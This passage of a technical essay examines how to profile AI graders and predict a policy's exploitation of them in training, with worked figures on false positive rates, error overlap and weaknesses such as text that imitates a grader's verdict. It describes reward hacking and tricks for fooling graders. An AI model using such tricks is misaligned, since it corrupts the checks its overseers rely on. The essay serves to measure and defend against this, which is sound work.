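In the training experiments, exploitation depended on several things that a difference in general scores leaves out, such as the difficulty of the problems and the tricks the policy tried. A profile records each of these separately. For each entry, a developer has to specify what to measure, on whose outputs, and in what unit. "Grading skill in maths" would be too vague, because it could mean many different measurements.

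### The entries

| Entry | Measured on | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Solving accuracy of both models | Their own answers to the same held-out problems, by domain and difficulty | Share right |
| False positive rate | This policy's current wrong answers in the domain | Share that the grader accepts |
| Error overlap | Both models' own answers to the same problems | CAPA, or the share of the policy's wrong answers that the grader also gives |
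| Exploit skill for each type of weakness | Answers in which the policy tries to exploit that weakness | Accepted wrong answers per 100 attempts |
| Information, tools and reasoning effort | The settings for each side | What each side can see and run, and its limit on reasoning |
| Amount of optimisation | The training run | Number of graded answers, or KL divergence |

Most of these units are proportions of answers, so they avoid a problem with ratings, where equal steps may not mean equal gains in ability.

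The policy's solving accuracy limits how much there is to exploit, and a profile should report it separately for each level of difficulty. Suppose a policy solves 95% of easy problems and 15% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its average accuracy is 55%, but 94% of its wrong answers are on hard problems, so the grader's performance on easy ones hardly matters.

The profile would have to report the false positive rate together with the share of right answers that the grader accepts, because a grader that rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero. The false positive rate also describes only what the policy does now. If a trick appears in one wrong answer in 1,000, a sample of 200 wrong answers has an 82% chance of missing it, and training can still make the trick common.

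A profile should include error overlap as well as the false positive rate. The two are related, since shared errors are one reason graders accept wrong answers, but a developer can calculate error overlap for pairs that nobody has tested. With twenty policies and twenty graders, calculating the overlap for every pair takes 40 sets of answers, whereas testing every pair takes 400 sets of verdicts.

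To profile exploit skill, the developer needs a list of the grader's weaknesses, such as accepting text that imitates a verdict or overlooking a skipped case. For each weakness, it is useful to measure how often the policy tries to exploit it unprompted and how often the grader accepts those attempts. Instructing a copy of the policy to fool the grader can show what the policy could do if it tried.

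Statistics alone can't supply this list. The ADeLe Team, which builds multidimensional tests of AI, explains in *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* that factor analysis looks for abilities that explain differences between models, so it misses an ability that nearly all models have or nearly all lack. It would miss a weakness common to all graders for the same reason. A policy in training could still find that weakness, so the list has to come from attacking graders and reading the outputs that fool them.

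The profile should include the grader's settings, because the same model with different settings is in effect a different grader. A 7-billion-parameter judge given an expert's reference answer outperformed GPT-4o without one. When Kenton and colleagues switched off their judge's hidden reasoning, the policy hacked the judge faster.

The amount of optimisation determines how much a given error rate matters. If a grader accepts 1% of a policy's wrong answers, and each verdict is independent, a policy that submits ten wrong answers has about a 10% chance of getting at least one accepted. The chance rises to 63% with 100 wrong answers and to over 99% with 500. Training also reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so later wrong answers are more likely to be accepted.

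### Strengths that offset weaknesses

To predict an outcome, a developer has to combine the profile's entries, and test theory offers two basic ways to do this. In a compensatory model, strength in one skill offsets weakness in another, as when a student who is poor at algebra passes a maths exam by doing well in geometry. In a non-compensatory model, a task needs every skill at once. For example, someone who knows no Japanese can't translate Finnish into Japanese, however good their Finnish is.

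The method used to combine chances of success on separate demands can greatly change the result. If a model has a 95% chance of meeting one demand of a task and a 20% chance of meeting another, averaging gives 57.5%. Multiplying, which treats both as necessary and independent, gives 19%.

A 2026 extension of the Epoch index uses a compensatory model with four abilities for each test-taker, including several groups of people. Each benchmark has a difficulty, a score that guessing would achieve, and a weight for each ability:

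expected score = guessing score + (1 − guessing score) × S(w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + w3 × a3 + w4 × a4 − difficulty)

The a's are the abilities, the w's are the weights, and S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the weights differ between benchmarks, the four abilities can't be reduced to one number, and the order of two models can change from one benchmark to another. Multidimensional Elo similarly allows their order to change from one opponent to another.

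Comparing people with models shows why one axis isn't enough. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but near chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite. The four axes roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests.

The four-axis version also predicted scores much better than the one-axis version. In a test that left out one score at a time, its log probability was about 1,000 units higher, with a standard error of 33. This test is easier than predicting scores for an entirely new model, because the program still had other scores from the same test-takers and benchmarks to learn from.

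The extension also had serious problems. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Repeated runs of the fitting program found different axes until the developers added the assumptions that human experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new models usually improve on earlier ones from the same family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the axis for practical tasks. A non-compensatory version didn't settle on an answer.

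A table of policies and graders would have similar empty cells unless somebody set out to fill them. Assuming that newer models are better would also be risky there, because a newer grader can have a weakness that its predecessor lacked.

### Scales defined in advance

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, chose their dimensions before looking at any results. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who compared graders across problems and policies.) Their system, ADeLe, has 18 scales for the demands of a question, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or the time a competent person would need. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, and written descriptions and examples define the levels. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and on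 a sample its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, estimated from questions where no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and it answered 62% of the questions behind that estimate correctly. Adding many more copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. A false positive rate depends on the mix of wrong answers just as accuracy depends on the mix of questions, which is a good reason to report the rate separately for each type of wrong answer.

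For each of 15 models, the researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The classifier used the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. The table gives the AUC for separating the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

| Method | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
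|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

A model's average accuracy is a weak baseline in this test. It predicts the same chance of success for every question, so its AUC is 0.5. In the version published in *Nature* under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) added a comparison with a single rating of each question's overall difficulty, and the 18 scales again predicted substantially better.

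They also predicted success without training a classifier, by using the function S to convert ability minus demand on each scale into a chance of success and then combining the chances. An ordinary average, which is compensatory, had an AUC of 0.741. A geometric mean, which one very low chance pulls down much further, had 0.738, and a formula between the two had 0.757. Ordinary questions seem to fit neither extreme, and the trained classifier did better than all three.

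These results are encouraging for profiles, but the scales all measure solving rather than grading. They also have flaws that a grading profile could easily repeat. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes a model with an ability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science. It will probably fail a question that demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science, but the failure counts against its formal science ability. The essay also points out that no question is rated above level 5, although the strongest models now have abilities above 5 on every scale.

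### Averages under optimisation

A policy's answers change to exploit its grader's worst weakness. Suppose a grader catches 99% of wrong answers for each of nine types of weakness and 40% for a tenth. Its average catch rate is (9 × 99% + 40%) / 10 = 93.1%, but if a policy finds the tenth, the grader catches only 40% of the wrong answers that exploit it. A grader that catches 90% of every type has a lower average but is much safer to train against.

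A simplified calculation shows how quickly the average can become irrelevant. It covers only the policy's wrong answers, which start out evenly divided among the ten types. In each round of training, the policy learns to produce the types in the proportions in which the grader accepted them. In the first round, accepted answers of the tenth type make up 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 of all wrong answers, and accepted answers of the other nine types make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The tenth type therefore rises from 10% of wrong answers to 87%. The grader's overall catch rate falls from 93% to 48%, and then to 40% after another round.

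If only one wrong answer in 1,000 is of the tenth type at first, the same process takes three rounds. If the policy never produces that type of answer, the weakness stays hidden. The attempt rate and the amount of optimisation therefore determine whether the average or the worst entry is the better forecast.

### One policy and two graders

Here is an illustrative profile for a policy that writes solutions to maths problems. It solves 60% of them. Of its wrong answers, 50% are arithmetic slips, 49% follow a wrong plan, and 1% contain a fake verdict, meaning text that imitates a grader's approval.

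| Entry | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 85% | 70% |
| Policy's wrong answers that the grader also gives | 10% | 20% |
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 90% |
| Arithmetic slips accepted | 5% | 15% |
| Wrong plans accepted | 20% | 30% |
| Fake verdicts accepted | 90% | 5% |
| Text the grader sees | Everything | Nothing after the final answer |

Grader A is the better solver and shares fewer of the policy's errors. Its false positive rate on the policy's current answers is about 13% (0.5 × 5% + 0.49 × 20% + 0.01 × 90%), compared with 22% for grader B. Grader A would do better than B on a general score, a maths score and a direct test on the policy.

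The same simplified training process gives these false positive rates:

| Rounds of training | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 22% |
| 1 | 22% | 25% |
| 2 | 39% | 27% |
| 3 | 65% | 28% |
| 4 | 82% | 29% |

A is better for checking finished answers once, and B is better for two or more rounds of training. Real training also reinforces right answers and moves in much smaller steps, so rounds don't convert directly into training steps.

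The developer can also use the profile to choose a remedy. If the developer cuts everything after the final answer before passing the output to A, and A's acceptance of fake verdicts falls to 5%, A is at least as good as B on every line of the profile. Given only a low general score for A, the developer might have bought a larger grader instead.

### Predicting pairs that nobody has tested

A profile with enough entries can fit any set of past results, so it should be tested on new ones. A developer could take six policies and six graders, measure the entries before training, and then train all 36 pairs for the same number of steps. After being fitted to the results from some pairs, the profile would have to predict the final false positive rates of the others more accurately than simpler methods do.

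Any test of a profile should compare it with strong simpler methods. An obvious one is the difference between two general scores. A harder one to beat fits a rating for each policy and each grader to the training results, which is the best that one strength score per model can do. A third is the grader's false positive rate before training, a single number that may predict later exploitation quite well. If a profile can't beat all three, its extra entries aren't worth measuring.

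The test is easiest when the developer hides individual pairs whose policy and grader both appear in other pairs. To test forecasting, the developer should hide every pair that involves a particular policy or any checkpoint from the same training run. Unfamiliar cases can be harder to predict. In ADeLe's results for OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

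The profile should also include a check on its list of weaknesses. The developer can sort the wrong answers into random groups of the same sizes as the real types and repeat the prediction. If the random groups predict as well, the types add nothing to the prediction.

None of the training experiments described earlier ran this test on a full profile. Lyu and colleagues came closest, because their exposure measure multiplies two entries, the attempt rate and the acceptance rate, without fitting any weights. But it predicts which trick will appear within a known pair, while this test requires predicting how far exploitation will go in an unknown one. Wang's 12 pairs were too few even to distinguish between two single-number explanations, so they couldn't support separate weights for six entries.

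### The case for one number

A single score requires much less testing than a profile. Epoch AI needs only four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to include a model in its index, and many such scores are already public. Testing ten policies against ten graders on ten weaknesses, with 200 wrong answers each time, takes 200,000 verdicts, and the policies change as they train. A developer with one policy and one grader needs 2,000 verdicts, which seems more reasonable, since each of Wang's small training runs used 9,600 in its first 150 steps. Finding 200 clear examples of each weakness would probably take more work than collecting the verdicts.

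Overfitting is a stronger objection. Using six of ADeLe's 19 measures instead of all of them lowered the AUC on unfamiliar benchmarks only from 0.747 to 0.742. In the *Nature* supplement, the gains levelled off after about eight measures, possibly because of overfitting, and the most useful measures differed between model families. Kearns found a related problem in methods based on scaling laws. These methods extract several capabilities from benchmark scores but fit them too closely to the benchmarks at hand. A profile should therefore be short, and a developer needs a reason to keep each entry.

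The developer can check whether the types of weakness are worth keeping by applying the two-by-two test to a table of graders and types of weakness instead of graders and policies. If the sums differ from zero by no more than sampling error would explain, the graders keep roughly the same order for every type, and one rating per grader is enough to rank them against that policy.

The best argument for one number is that decisions need a threshold. A developer either continues a training run or stops it, and a profile with ten entries makes it easy to emphasise the favourable ones. Any fixed rule for turning a profile into a decision also amounts to a single score with a cut-off. But that score can depend on the particular policy, grader and use. The need for a threshold therefore doesn't support the strong claim, which requires a number for each model before anyone knows which policy and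 grader will be paired.

A worst-case number for a named use is a sensible compromise. For the maths example, it could be the highest false positive rate any attack achieved against this grader, with these settings, within 1,000 training steps of this policy. The developer would train several copies of the policy against the grader, add deliberate attacks on each known weakness, and compare the highest rate with a limit set beforehand.

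The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, because it partly reflects chance. If a grader accepts exactly 10% of wrong answers for each of ten weaknesses, and the developer tests 50 answers for each, the highest measured rate will average about 17%. Retesting the worst weakness on new answers corrects this.

The larger error is usually to understate the worst case, because the developer can count only the attacks that somebody found. Defended versions of KataGo rarely or never lost to old adversaries, but new adversaries beat them in most games. Developers should therefore report a worst-case number together with the computing power used to search for attacks, and should stop relying on that number when the policy, the grader or their settings change.

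The worst-case false positive rate can also be too cautious a measure. Grader A's worst rate is 90% and grader B's is 30%, so a developer who only wants to filter finished answers once would choose B on this measure, even though B would let through more wrong answers than A. For that use, the right measure is the false positive rate on the policy's current answers. The worst case matters when the policy can learn from the grader's verdicts.
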